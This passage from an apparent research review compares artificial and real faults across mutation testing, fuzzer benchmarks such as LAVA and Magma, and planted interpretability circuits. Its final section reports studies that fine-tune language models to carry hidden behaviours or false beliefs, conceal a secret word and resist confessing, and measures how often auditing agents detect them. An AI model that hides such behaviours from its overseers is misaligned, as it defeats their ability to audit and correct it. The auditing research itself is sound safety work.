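| Suite size, share of the pool | Suites that detect the fault | Highest possible correlation | Observed correlation | Observed ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
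| 5% | 69% | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 15% | 98% | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 99.4% | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The observed correlation falls by almost three quarters from the first row to the last, but its ratio to the maximum possible correlation barely changes. At the largest size, the correlation is only 0.12, but that is more than half the maximum. In the study by Papadakis and colleagues, most faults had a detection probability below 0.1 or above 0.9 at 11 of the 20 suite sizes.

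The ceiling doesn't fully explain why the correlation was weaker when suite size was fixed. When the suites for the same fault varied randomly in size, 78% of them detected it and the correlation was 0.70. The formula gives a maximum of about 0.71 for that detection rate, so fixing the size seems to have weakened the relationship even relative to the maximum. The comparison is rough, because scores from suites of very different sizes probably don't follow a normal distribution, but it suggests that Papadakis and colleagues were right that size contributes to the correlation.

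For another fault, which only one test in its pool detects, the correlation rose from 0.39 when suites varied in size to between 0.57 and 0.70 when size was fixed. If size were simply inflating the correlation, fixing size should have lowered the correlation for this fault too.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the question of whether size or mutation score "explains" fault detection is ill-posed. The two are so closely related in practice that holding one constant leaves little variation in the other. If they always rose together, fixing the size would also fix the score, and it would be impossible to calculate a correlation between score and fault detection.

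When a developer writes tests for undetected mutants, the suite grows and detects more real faults. The mutants help by prompting these extra tests, so holding suite size constant removes part of their benefit. The same correlations could arise if suite size independently affected both mutant detection and fault detection. Data on random suites can't distinguish these explanations, particularly since developers don't build suites by picking tests at random until they reach a fixed number.

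We can answer the narrower question of whether it helps to choose tests by the mutants they detect when someone can use only a certain number of tests.

### Using mutants to improve a test suite

Papadakis and colleagues' own data suggest that detecting mutants does predict detecting real faults. They compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores to all suites of the same size. The high-scoring suites were significantly more likely to detect the real fault for 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. For those faults, their detection rate was higher by an average of 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C. These averages overstate the typical benefit because they exclude faults without a significant improvement. But they show that the highest-scoring suites can have a considerable advantage even when the correlation across all suites is weak.

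Chen and colleagues built suites more realistically, by considering developers' tests in random order and adding a test only if it detected a mutant that the suite had missed. They also built suites by adding tests that ran code the suite had not yet run, and compared both kinds with random suites of the same size. They repeated this 100 times for each of the 231 Java faults.

Choosing tests by coverage and choosing them by mutants both beat random selection. At first, coverage worked as well as mutants or slightly better, but it stopped helping sooner because eventually no remaining test reached new code, while many mutants were still undetected. The best strategy throughout was to choose tests by coverage until it stopped helping and then switch to mutants. So mutants do more than make a suite larger, but much of their value comes after developers have gained what they can from coverage,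 which takes less computation.

The experiment at Google tested whether developers respond to mutants. The system shows mutants during code review, when other programmers examine a proposed change. It mutates only code that the existing tests run, and reports only mutants that those tests miss. To avoid overwhelming people, it generates at most one mutant per line and reports at most seven per file. By 2021, it had generated 14.7 million mutants in about 447,000 files.

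Petrović and colleagues compared these files with files from projects where developers saw only coverage reports. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more they added to or edited its tests in later changes. The rank correlation was 0.90, compared with −0.24 for the files with only coverage reports. The 0.90 was calculated from average amounts of test editing, so the relationship for individual files must be noisier.

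The tests also seemed to get better. As developers saw more mutants in a file, new mutants in that file became less likely to survive (rank correlation −0.50). The developers had not seen these new mutants when they wrote the earlier tests, so those tests did more than catch the mutants they had already seen.

However, projects chose whether to use the system, so some of the difference may come from teams that already cared more about testing. Petrović and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, such as larger code changes, but could not randomly assign projects to use the system. They also measured test quality by the mutants the tests detected and didn't measure whether fewer real bugs reached users.

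Their analysis of past bugs partly fills this gap. For the 70% of bugs that were coupled, showing developers a mutant could have alerted them to a missing test when they introduced the bug. The system wouldn't necessarily have prevented all of these bugs, because the analysis generated every possible mutant in the relevant lines, while developers would have seen at most one per line. This difference may not matter much, since tests usually detect either most of the mutants in a line or few of them. But developers would also have had to respond by writing a test that happened to expose the bug.

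### Using mutants to rank tools

A tool developer needs mutants to rank competing tools correctly, as well as to warn of missing tests. Luo, Moran and colleagues tested whether they do in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, using eight techniques that decide the order in which to run a suite's tests. A good order exposes faults early, which saves time when the suite is large.

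The usual measure is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For a single fault and a suite of $n$ tests, where the $k$th test is the first to detect the fault,

$$\text{APFD}=1-\frac{k}{n}+\frac{1}{2n}.$$

If the third of ten tests is the first to detect the fault, the score is 1 − 0.3 + 0.05, or 0.75. Luo and colleagues calculated this score for the 357 Java faults and for more than 35,000 mutants in the same five programs.

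| How the technique orders tests | APFD on real faults | APFD on mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Different topics first | 0.700 | 0.832 |
| Different wording first | 0.696 | 0.834 |
| Random, but spread out by coverage | 0.657 | 0.800 |
| Most code covered first | 0.610 | 0.757 |
| Genetic search for a good order | 0.600 | 0.784 |
| Most new methods called first | 0.597 | 0.818 |
| Most methods called first | 0.594 | 0.743 |
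| Most new code covered first | 0.583 | 0.897 |

The technique in the last row is the best on mutants and the worst on real faults. Someone relying on mutants would have chosen it with some confidence, since it led the next technique by 0.06. Across all eight techniques, Kendall's rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.14. Of the 28 pairs of techniques, 16 are in the same order on mutants as on real faults, and random guessing would get 14 on average.

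That one technique accounts for much of the disagreement. Without it, the two rankings agree on 16 of 21 pairs, and the correlation rises to 0.52. The ranking on real faults is also uncertain, because the pairwise tests found no significant differences between the techniques. Even a perfect set of mutants could not reliably reproduce an order that is partly due to chance. The study is good evidence that the top technique on mutants can differ from the top technique on real faults, but weaker evidence that mutants are almost useless for ranking.

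The result also depends on the measure. When Luo and colleagues accounted for each test's running time, the rank correlation rose to 0.57, or agreement on 22 of 28 pairs. Some techniques tend to run slow tests first, which slows them down whether the faults are real or artificial. Part of the better agreement may therefore reflect test speed rather than any resemblance between mutants and real faults.

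The table also shows that mutants can overestimate absolute performance, with an average APFD of 0.81 on mutants and 0.63 on real faults. Many mutants are easy to detect or redundant, meaning that any test that detects some other mutant also detects them. When Luo and colleagues removed these mutants, the average fell to 0.60, close to that for real faults, but the rank correlation also fell slightly, from 0.14 to −0.07. A realistic overall detection rate is therefore not evidence that a benchmark ranks tools correctly.

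The rankings agreed better for faults that resemble mutants. Luo and colleagues grouped the real faults by type, using Just and colleagues' classification, and calculated the APFD correlation within each program. The correlation averaged 0.29 for faults coupled to mutants and zero for faults that no suitable rule could produce.

Differences between programs were even larger. For coupled faults, the correlation was 0.71 in the Closure compiler but −0.14 in Joda-Time, a date and time library. Luo and colleagues looked at some of the bug fixes for a possible explanation. Closure has complicated control flow, and developers often fixed its bugs by changing conditions, which mutation rules also change. The rankings also disagreed in Lang, a library for text and arrays, where fixes more often involved larger changes such as adding code to handle errors.

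## Do tools that find injected bugs also find real ones?

Success on injected bugs can be a poor guide to success on real ones. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on programs that contained both kinds. In the three programs with known real bugs, the fuzzers together found 155 of 204 injected bugs and none of the 50 real ones. The test was unfair to the fuzzers in several ways, but it also showed a real difference in where the two kinds of bug were.

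A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and records the ones that make it crash. It is a closer precedent for a circuit-discovery method than a test suite is, because both are search tools judged by what they find. Fuzzing research also lacked ground truth. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, who introduced a bug-injection tool in *LAVA* (2016), pointed out that nobody could measure the share of bugs a tool missed. One earlier team had needed about six months to assemble 14 well-documented real bugs.

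False discoveries are less of a problem for fuzzers than for circuit discovery. A fuzzer supplies an input with each crash, so anyone can rerun the program on that input and check that it crashes.

### How LAVA injects a bug

LAVA first runs a program on a sample input and tracks where each byte goes. It looks for bytes that influence few or no branches and go through little computation. Changing these bytes barely affects what the program does, so they make a good trigger. LAVA then picks a later point in the same run and adds code there that corrupts memory if the bytes equal a chosen constant.

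In this example, `b` holds four such bytes:

```
original:  memcpy(d, s, n+c);
injected:  memcpy(d + (b == 0x6c617661) * b, s, n+c);
```

The original line copies `n+c` bytes from address `s` to address `d`. In the injected version, the comparison equals 0 for almost every input, so the copy works as before. If the four bytes match the constant, which spells "lava" in text, the comparison equals 1 and the program writes to an address about 1.8 billion bytes away from `d`.

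LAVA then compiles the program, runs it on an input that contains the constant, and keeps the bug only if the program crashes. Each remaining bug therefore has an input known to trigger it, and a tool's miss rate can be calculated using the exact number of bugs.

The best-known collection, LAVA-M, contains 2,265 of these bugs in four small Unix utilities. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tried a fuzzer and a symbolic execution tool on it for five hours per program. Symbolic execution works out the conditions an input must meet to reach a piece of code, then solves for an input that meets them. Together the tools found only 41 bugs, with just two found by both. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues took this small overlap as a sign that the bugs weren't tailored to one search strategy.

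### How fuzzers came to exploit the form

Every bug in LAVA-M is triggered when four bytes of input match a particular constant. A random guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right, but the constants are stored in the compiled program, so a user can extract them and give them to the fuzzer as a dictionary of values to try. Bundt and colleagues measured the effect on AFL, a widely used fuzzer. In 24-hour runs, it found 15 of 861 injected bugs without a dictionary and 655 with one.

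Another technique splits the four-byte comparison into four one-byte comparisons. Many fuzzers keep any input that makes the program run new code and build further inputs from it. After the split, each correct byte leads to new code, so the fuzzer can find the bytes one at a time. Once it is changing the right part of the input, it needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses.

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had warned that comparing bytes one by one would make the bugs easier for some tools to find, and recommended a mixture of triggers for any full evaluation. LAVA-M has only one kind of trigger because the other kinds interfered with each other when a program contained many bugs.

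In *Of Bugs and Baselines* (2018), one of LAVA's creators tried both techniques with AFL on `who`, the utility that contains 2,136 of the 2,265 bugs, and warned readers not to choose a fuzzer based on the results.

This kind of benchmark can also mislead people about why a tool works. The fuzzer Angora far outperformed its competitors on LAVA-M, and its creators gave much of the credit to a new search method based on gradient descent. *When Results Are All That Matters* (Zeller, Just and Greshake, 2019) found that random search did about as well. Angora was copying the constant from each bug's trigger condition into the right place in the input, so it nearly always satisfied the condition on the first try, without needing gradient descent.

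Angora's creators had compared gradient descent with random search, but the comparison was biased toward gradient descent. They started both methods from inputs that AFL had generated by random changes, so the conditions that random search could easily meet were already solved. Their implementation of gradient descent also copied constants. Zeller and colleagues don't conclude that gradient descent is useless, and Angora's creators say it helps with other kinds of condition. Angora's high score was real, but it was mostly evidence that copying constants works on bugs triggered by constants.

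### Injected and real bugs in the same programs

Bundt and colleagues tested fuzzers on the four LAVA-M programs and 16 from Rode0day, a competition with newer injected bugs. Their experiments lasted from one to 28 days and took 83.5 years of processor time in total. In the Rode0day programs, the fuzzers found 828 of 978 injected bugs. Of the 150 they missed, 96 were in one image decoder whose bugs came without triggering inputs and may be impossible to trigger.

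Three of the programs also contained real bugs that people had reported publicly.

| Program | Injected bugs found | Known real bugs found | Code needed for real bugs that no fuzzer reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `file` | 72 of 72 | 0 of 4 | 13 of 1,831 blocks |
| `sqlite` | 24 of 56 | 0 of 18 | 3,507 of 10,454 blocks |
| `tcpdump` | 59 of 76 | 0 of 28 | – |

The zeros in the third column exaggerate the difference. Bundt and colleagues had triggering inputs for 17 of the `tcpdump` bugs, but all 17 needed different command-line settings from the ones in the experiment, so no input could have exposed them. Most of the real bugs also required AddressSanitizer, a checking tool that makes a program crash as soon as it misuses memory. Bundt and colleagues left it off because LAVA's bugs cause crashes without it. A fuzzer could therefore have triggered a real bug without anyone noticing.

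The real bugs were also a selected group, because developers had fuzzed `file` for years and had presumably fixed the easy ones, while nobody had removed the easy injected bugs. The hand-seeded faults that Andrews and colleagues studied were unusually hard to detect for a similar reason. Bundt and colleagues add that improved versions of two fuzzers later found three of the four `file` bugs, though never more than one in a 24-hour run.

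The last column is better evidence, because a fuzzer can reach code whether or not a bug causes a crash. In `sqlite`, the fuzzers missed a third of the code that runs when the known bugs occur, so they would have missed at least some of those bugs even with AddressSanitizer switched on.

### Why the injected bugs were easier

Bundt and colleagues define the main path as the code that fuzzers typically reach within an hour. In the three programs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs were on the main path or one jump away. All the injected bugs in `file` were that close, but the two real bugs in `file` that didn't need AddressSanitizer were at least two functions away from the main path.

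LAVA guarantees that its bugs work by placing each one along a previously observed run, so at least one input is certain to reach it. However, a fuzzer can usually reach the same code quickly. Bundt and colleagues argue that fuzzing time rises exponentially as bugs get further from code the fuzzer has already reached. If so, a fuzzer could be very good at solving triggers near the main path and still make little progress towards distant bugs.

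The image decoder shows how hard this problem is to avoid. Its builders put 97 bugs at the edge of the code that earlier inputs had reached, and the fuzzers found one. Without inputs that trigger the other 96 bugs, nobody can tell how many were hard to find and how many were impossible.

Newer versions of LAVA also made the triggers more complicated. Some bugs combine three values from the input, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and corrupt memory only if

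$$xy-z=C$$

for some constant $C$. A dictionary that contains $C$ should be of little use here, because no single value has to equal $C$. However, a fuzzer can set $x$ and $y$ to 0, which leaves $-z=C$, or set $y$ to 1 and $z$ to 0, which leaves $x=C$. Bundt and colleagues found solutions of both kinds among the fuzzers' inputs. For one such bug in `tcpdump`, Angora needed a median of about 100 seconds, while AFL found it only in the week-long experiment, after a median of three days.

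The changes made the bugs harder to find overall. The median time to find a bug was about one minute in the easier LAVA-M programs, four minutes in the easier Rode0day programs and three hours in the harder ones. Even three hours is well within an ordinary fuzzing run, and most of the bugs were still close to the main path.

### Putting real bugs back

*Magma*, a benchmark by Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), uses real bugs made by programmers. The team read old bug reports for seven widely used programs and libraries, worked out which code changes had fixed each bug, and undid those changes in the current versions. Magma has 118 bugs of 11 types, whereas LAVA-M has one type.

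Magma also records whether a fuzzer reaches the faulty code, triggers the fault and detects it. These records would have helped to explain the zeros in the comparison by Bundt and colleagues, by showing whether a fuzzer never reached a bug and needed a better search, or triggered it without detecting it and needed a better checking tool. To record a trigger, Magma evaluates a condition written by hand for each bug. It evaluates the condition without adding a branch to the program, because a fuzzer that looks for new branches could use the added branch as a clue.

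The main drawback is the labour, which limits the number of bugs, although two undergraduates with no security experience added over 60 in one semester. A less obvious drawback is that later changes to a program may have made an old bug impossible to trigger. Such a bug lowers every fuzzer's score, just as an equivalent mutant lowers every test suite's. Hazimeh and colleagues mark a bug as verified once a fuzzer triggers it, but a bug that no fuzzer has triggered could be either very hard or impossible to trigger.

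The handwritten conditions can also be wrong, even when the bugs are real. Hazimeh and colleagues illustrate their method with a line that divides by `a * b`, and they record a trigger if `a` or `b` is 0. But the product can also overflow to 0 when neither number is 0, as with the faulty `u * v == 0` check in the mathematics library, and the division then fails without being recorded. This example is not one of the 118 bugs.

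Finally, the set contains only known bugs and stays fixed between updates, so developers can tune a fuzzer to it, as they could with LAVA-M.

### Undoing code that looks like a fix

Zhang, Patterson and colleagues (2022), in *FixReverter*, automated a similar idea. They studied the fixes for 814 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and found three patterns that together described 170 of them. The most common is a check that stops before the program uses a bad value:

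```
if (oheader == NULL)
    continue;
```

FixReverter searches a program for checks that match a bug-fix pattern, whether or not they were added to fix a bug. It then analyses the program without running it, to estimate whether execution can reach the check and whether the checked value can later cause a memory error. If both seem possible, it disables the check. The resulting bug looks like a programmer's oversight and has no magic constant for a bug-finding tool to copy. Because FixReverter doesn't need to observe a run, it can also place bugs far from the main execution path.

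Zhang and colleagues injected 7,910 bugs into ten programs and ran five fuzzers for 24 hours, three times each. The fuzzers reached 24% of the bugs and met the trigger condition for 8%, but only 219 bugs, or under 3%, caused a crash on their own.

Nobody knows how many of the other 7,691 injected bugs could cause a crash. A bug can pass the analysis even if no input triggers it or its bad value never does any harm. The 219 bugs that fuzzers found are useful for comparing fuzzers, particularly as 42 of them were found by only one fuzzer, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate. So FixReverter produces more realistic bugs than LAVA, but without LAVA's exact count of the bugs that can be found.

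Another complication is that bugs in the same program can interact. The fuzzers also found 221 combinations of bugs that caused a crash only when all the bugs in the combination were present. Zhang and colleagues identified these by rerunning each crashing input with different subsets of the bugs switched on. Such crashes may resemble failures in a program with several mistakes, but they wouldn't occur if each copy of the program had only one bug.

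The bugs are also less varied than a reader might expect from the total. One pattern accounts for 6,742 of them, and the three patterns together describe only about a fifth of the fixes the team studied.

### Mutating everything

Mutation testing avoids the need to choose particular bugs. Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) used it to evaluate fuzzers in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*. They generated 141,278 mutants of seven test programs using 31 rules, some based on known security flaws. Having so many mutants makes it difficult to tune a fuzzer to particular faults.

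Fuzzing every mutant separately would have taken too long, so Görz and colleagues first let each fuzzer explore the original program, then tested which mutants the resulting inputs detected. They fuzzed the rest for an hour each, combining mutants that seemed unlikely to interfere with one another. Even so, evaluating one fuzzer took about four years of processor time.

The best fuzzer, AFL++, detected 8.8% of the mutants. This is weak evidence of how many security bugs it would miss, because its inputs never reached 69% of the mutants and many of those they did reach don't cause crashes. Görz and colleagues inspected 100 mutants that had survived 24 hours of fuzzing. Only five might have crashed the program. Eleven were equivalent to the original, and 84 changed its behaviour in ways unlikely to cause a crash, so a fuzzer that watches for crashes had little chance of detecting them.

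Reaching new code also accounts for nearly all the detections. Inputs generated on the original program detected 97.5% of the mutants that any fuzzer detected. The benchmark therefore barely tests whether a fuzzer can target suspicious code, though this may be because the four fuzzers could do little targeting.

To check the mutants' realism, Görz and colleagues examined 100 recent vulnerabilities and judged that their rules could recreate 71 of them. This is close to the coupling rates for ordinary bugs, but the standard is looser because they counted a match even if the mutant also broke something else. For example, a mutant that reverses a safety check accepts bad input but also rejects all valid input, which may make it much easier to notice than the original vulnerability.

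| Benchmark | Bugs | Programs | Known to be triggerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA-M | 2,265 | 4 | Yes, all of them |
| Magma | 118 | 7 | Only those with a triggering input |
| FixReverter | 7,910 | 10 | 219 cause a crash on their own |
| Mutation analysis | 141,278 | 7 | Only those that a fuzzer has detected |

### Do the benchmarks agree on the best fuzzer?

Görz and colleagues say their ranking largely confirms earlier ones. Three of their four fuzzers were also in the FixReverter study, and those three rank in the same order in both studies.

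| Fuzzer | FixReverter bugs that caused a crash on their own (median) | Mutants detected |
|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 146 | 8.8% |
| Eclipser | 139 | – |
| AFL | 120 | 8.4% |
| libFuzzer | 115 | 7.5% |
| FairFuzz | 108 | – |
| Honggfuzz | – | 8.7% |

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Two random orderings of three fuzzers would match one time in six, and AFL++ is a later development of AFL, so its lead over AFL is no surprise. The two benchmarks also overlap, since both include the program `curl`. Agreement between two artificial benchmarks also doesn't show that either predicts success on unknown bugs.

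Some of the differences are also too small to rank the tools reliably. AFL++ detected 91 more mutants than Honggfuzz out of about 12,300 each, but without the test program `curl`, Honggfuzz would have led by 135. AFL++ was ahead on five of the seven test programs. If the two were equally good, it would lead on at least five 23% of the time. *SoK* (2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers, found that many disregard existing guidelines on statistical tests, so other published rankings may be no more reliable.

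Ranking tools by the real bugs they find also has problems. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which fuzzers that reached more code also tended to find more bugs, but the two measures did not agree strongly on which fuzzer was best. Görz and colleagues object that such a result depends on where the known bugs are. If most of them are in the code that reads a program's input, a crude fuzzer will look better than one that generates valid inputs and tests the program's inner workings.

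The fuzzers ranked rather differently on LAVA-style bugs. In the 16 Rode0day programs, QSYM found the most bugs in ten and Angora in two. QSYM uses a form of symbolic execution to solve for the inputs it needs, and Angora tracks which input bytes affect each condition, so both are well suited to LAVA's triggers. FairFuzz came second in three programs and AFL++ in only two, although AFL++ was first and FairFuzz last on FixReverter's bugs. Neither of the later studies included QSYM or Angora, so their agreement doesn't show whether the tools best suited to LAVA's bugs would keep their lead on more realistic ones.

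## How closely do planted circuits resemble learned ones?

InterpBench's networks look much more like naturally trained ones than Tracr's compiled networks do. But the tests for this compare weights and accuracy rather than mechanisms, and networks trained with plain IIT do just as well on them, even though plain IIT often fails to plant a circuit properly. The indirect object identification (IOI) task has both a planted and a learned circuit, and the two look very different.

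### Comparing weights and responses to damage

To test how realistic planted circuits are, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on correct answers alone and called them "natural". They compared these with Tracr networks and with networks trained by SIIT and by plain IIT, which lacks SIIT's strictness loss.

One comparison of networks for `frac_prevs` used only the output matrix of the first MLP. It measured the KL divergence between the networks' histograms of that matrix's weights.

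They also compared how ablation affected the networks' accuracy. They ran ACDC on each network at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated the nodes that ACDC rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy at each threshold. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the natural network's accuracy curve consistently correlated more strongly with the SIIT network's than with the Tracr network's. The correlations in the table are averages over five tasks.

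| Networks compared | KL divergence between weights (lower means more alike) | Correlation between damage curves (higher means more alike) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural and Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Natural and SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Natural and IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| SIIT and IIT | 0.04 | 0.79 |

SIIT removes the most obvious oddity of Tracr networks, their mostly zero weights. But a histogram of the weights doesn't show where each one is. Shuffling the entries of a weight matrix would leave the histogram unchanged but almost certainly destroy the computation.

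The correlations have a similar weakness, because they compare the shapes of the curves and not their heights. If one network's accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and another's falls from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the correlation is exactly 1, although the second network is half as accurate at every point. Accuracy also tends to fall in any network as ACDC rejects more nodes, so networks with different mechanisms can have similar curves.

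Plain IIT scores slightly better than SIIT on both measures, but Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a conclusion. IIT scores this well even though it doesn't reliably keep the computation inside the planted circuit, so a good score on these tests is weak evidence that planting worked.

The networks in these comparisons also differed from the ones in the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues trained new SIIT and natural networks with the same architecture as the Tracr ones, so that all three had the same number of edges. The comparisons therefore left out the benchmark's spare attention heads, which are probably among its least natural parts.

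### The same task, planted and learned

IOI allows a more direct comparison, because Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of resampling each node in both their planted network and GPT-2 small. Their GPT-2 figures leave out the first layer's MLP, whose place in the circuit is unclear.

| Network | Median effect inside the circuit | Median effect outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Planted IOI network | 0.99 | 0.00 |
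| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.008 |

In the planted network, every circuit node has an effect of at least 0.48 and no outside node has an effect above 0.001, so any cut-off between those values would separate the two groups perfectly. This is impossible in GPT-2, where a quarter of the circuit nodes have effects of 0.008 or less, which is no more than the median for outside nodes.

Part of this contrast comes from how people drew the circuits. The planted circuit assigns each of its three steps to a whole layer, while the GPT-2 circuit divides the work among 26 heads. The GPT-2 circuit was also found by hand and may contain mistakes. But Gupta and colleagues suggest that the learned circuit may be more spread out or more redundant, which would fit the backup that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2.

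Training discourages redundancy in the 69 later InterpBench networks, because their strictness loss resamples several spare components at once. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes one reason learned circuits are hard to find. Tan and colleagues note that standard discovery methods may recover only part of a redundant mechanism.

### Other signs of artefact

Each InterpBench network implements only one algorithm, so its spare components are mostly idle. In a language model, a head that is irrelevant to the current task may still be processing grammar or punctuation. If the clean and corrupted prompts differ in these respects, a discovery method has to disregard the resulting change in the head's output. InterpBench rarely tests this, so it may underestimate how many false edges a method would return in a language model.

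The networks are also tiny. The planted IOI network has six layers and a residual stream with 64 dimensions, compared with 12 layers and 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small. The largest network in the test set that Tan and colleagues used has 1,520 edges, about a twentieth as many as GPT-2's graph.

Gupta and colleagues say they did not test sparse autoencoders on their networks because the networks have too few features to show superposition. The absence of superposition matters less for methods that select whole heads and MLPs. It could still make circuits easier for these methods to find, because a component that reads one feature is unlikely to pick up interference from other features that share its direction.

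A less visible difference is that the networks based on Tracr programs, like the ones Tracr itself produces, have no normalization layers. Tan and colleagues explain that one component's output therefore reaches the next through a fixed linear map. Their discovery method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), uses this map to calculate the method's inputs. In most transformers, normalization rescales the signal by an amount that depends on the prompt, so the same calculation would be only approximate.

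### Why small gradients could mislead a method

Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT networks. They suggest that training the networks to 100% accuracy under interventions could cause this, and that the small gradients could explain why edge attribution patching (EAP) and subnetwork probing did worse than ACDC.

A task with two possible answers shows how near-certainty affects EAP. Let $z$ be the gap between the network's scores for the right and wrong answers, and let $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ be the probability it gives to the right one. The cross-entropy loss is $L=-\log p$, and its slope is

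$$\frac{dL}{dz}=-(1-p).$$

At $p=0.999$, the slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is only −0.001. Suppose that replacing an edge reverses the answer by moving $z$ from 6.9 to −6.9. The loss rises by about 6.9, but EAP multiplies the change in $z$ by the initial slope and predicts a rise of only 0.014. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) instead uses the average slope along the path, which is −0.5, and correctly predicts a rise of 6.9.

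An error of this size doesn't necessarily harm a method that only ranks edges, because on any one prompt the factor $1-p$ is the same for every edge and doesn't change their order. Small gradients change the ranking only if they affect some edges more than others, which could happen in several ways.

Averaging over prompts is one way this factor can affect the ranking. A prompt on which the network gives the right answer a probability of 90% has a factor of 0.1, so it counts a hundred times as much as a prompt on which that probability is 99.9%. A few unusual prompts could therefore determine the ranking.

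Sharply focused attention, as in Tracr's list-reversing program, could also change the ranking. If a head gives one position an attention weight of $A$, the slope of that weight with respect to the position's score is $A(1-A)$, or about 0.001 when $A$ is 0.999. Because EAP estimates effects from gradients, it would then underrate edges that carry queries and keys, but not edges that carry values.

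Numerical tasks have a different problem. Gupta and colleagues used absolute error as the loss for these tasks, and its slope is +1 if the answer is slightly too high and −1 if it is slightly too low. In an almost perfect network the sign is close to arbitrary, so an edge's scores on different prompts may cancel out.

The evidence that small gradients caused EAP's poor results is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that EAP's median AUROC was close to the best on a set of SIIT networks that included some of the networks Gupta and colleagues had used, with the same weights. So small gradients don't prevent EAP from working on SIIT networks in general, though they may still explain why it did badly on a few.

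It is also unclear whether planting causes the small gradients, because any network that is almost certain of its answers has a nearly flat cross-entropy loss. Pretrained language models tend to be less certain, and the four that Mueller and colleagues tested on IOI gave the right name between 71% and 99% of the time. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train natural networks on the same tasks to the same accuracy and compare their gradients with those of the planted networks. They could also run EAP on copies of the SIIT networks saved earlier in training, when the networks were less certain.

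### Does failure on InterpBench imply failure on large models?

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, in that a method that can't recover accurate circuits there won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models. If they are right, the benchmark is useful for ruling out methods, even if success on it proves little.

The claim holds only if planted circuits are no harder for that method to find than learned ones. A small network with one algorithm is simpler for a person to understand, but that doesn't make its circuit easier for every method to find. If flat slopes do mislead EAP, it could fail on a small SIIT network and succeed on a larger model that assigns lower probability to its answers.

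Mueller and colleagues' results include a possible counterexample. Exact patching did worse than random scores on their planted IOI network, but it had the best faithfulness result of any method on the same task in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 is not a state-of-the-art model, but the claim includes no reason to treat it as an exception.

However, exact patching may have ranked the circuit's edges low only because their scores were negative. Reversing the ranking would raise its AUROC from 0.28 to 0.72, slightly above the 0.71 for EAP-IG with interpolated inputs. Ranking the edges by absolute score would help test this explanation.

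There is clearer evidence of the reverse pattern, in which a method scores respectably on a planted circuit but fails on a learned one. The information flow routes method also had an AUROC of 0.71 on the planted network, but on IOI in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, the circuits it found were less faithful than random ones. This doesn't contradict the worst-case claim, which concerns only methods that fail on planted circuits.

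When a method fails on InterpBench, there is therefore reason to look for the cause before discarding it. A method that can't follow information through two attention heads in a row will probably also fail to do so in a language model. But if the method fails because the network assigns unusually high probability to its answers, the result may not apply to language models.

### Hidden behaviours implanted in language models

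Researchers also plant hidden behaviours or false beliefs in much larger language models by fine-tuning them (training them further on a smaller dataset). They then test whether auditing tools can discover what was planted. These implants have no labelled edges, so they don't test circuit discovery, but they show how much the method of planting can affect detection.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from artificial documents, some gave harmful advice, and some had been trained to conceal a secret word. They ran each model and its original version on ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, then averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens.

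From this difference alone, the team could tell what many of the models had learned. When they translated it into words, many of the words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. When they added a multiple of it to the activations of a model fine-tuned to express a love of cats, and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cats.

They then gave these results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to each model. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

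Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset share a subject, so a model can predict them better by always representing that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along the trace with the original model's values. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. Even one ordinary document for every ten about the implant reduced them considerably, although in one model this also weakened the implanted beliefs. Broad training, like that used to turn a language model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. A tool that relies on these traces would therefore do very well on narrow implants but could fail on behaviours that emerge from broader training.

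*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) implanted the same behaviours in different ways. It gave copies of a 70-billion-parameter model one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Some copies learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, others from documents that described it. They were also trained not to confess, either by imitating good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or with KTO, which uses both good and bad examples. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

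An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. Averaged over the tool sets, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had supervised training against confession, and 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from demonstrations and had KTO training.

How much a tool helped also depended on how the behaviour was implanted. On the easiest models, tools that read or change a model's activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with KTO training, the same tools lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points, whether the behaviour came from documents or demonstrations. On the hardest models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

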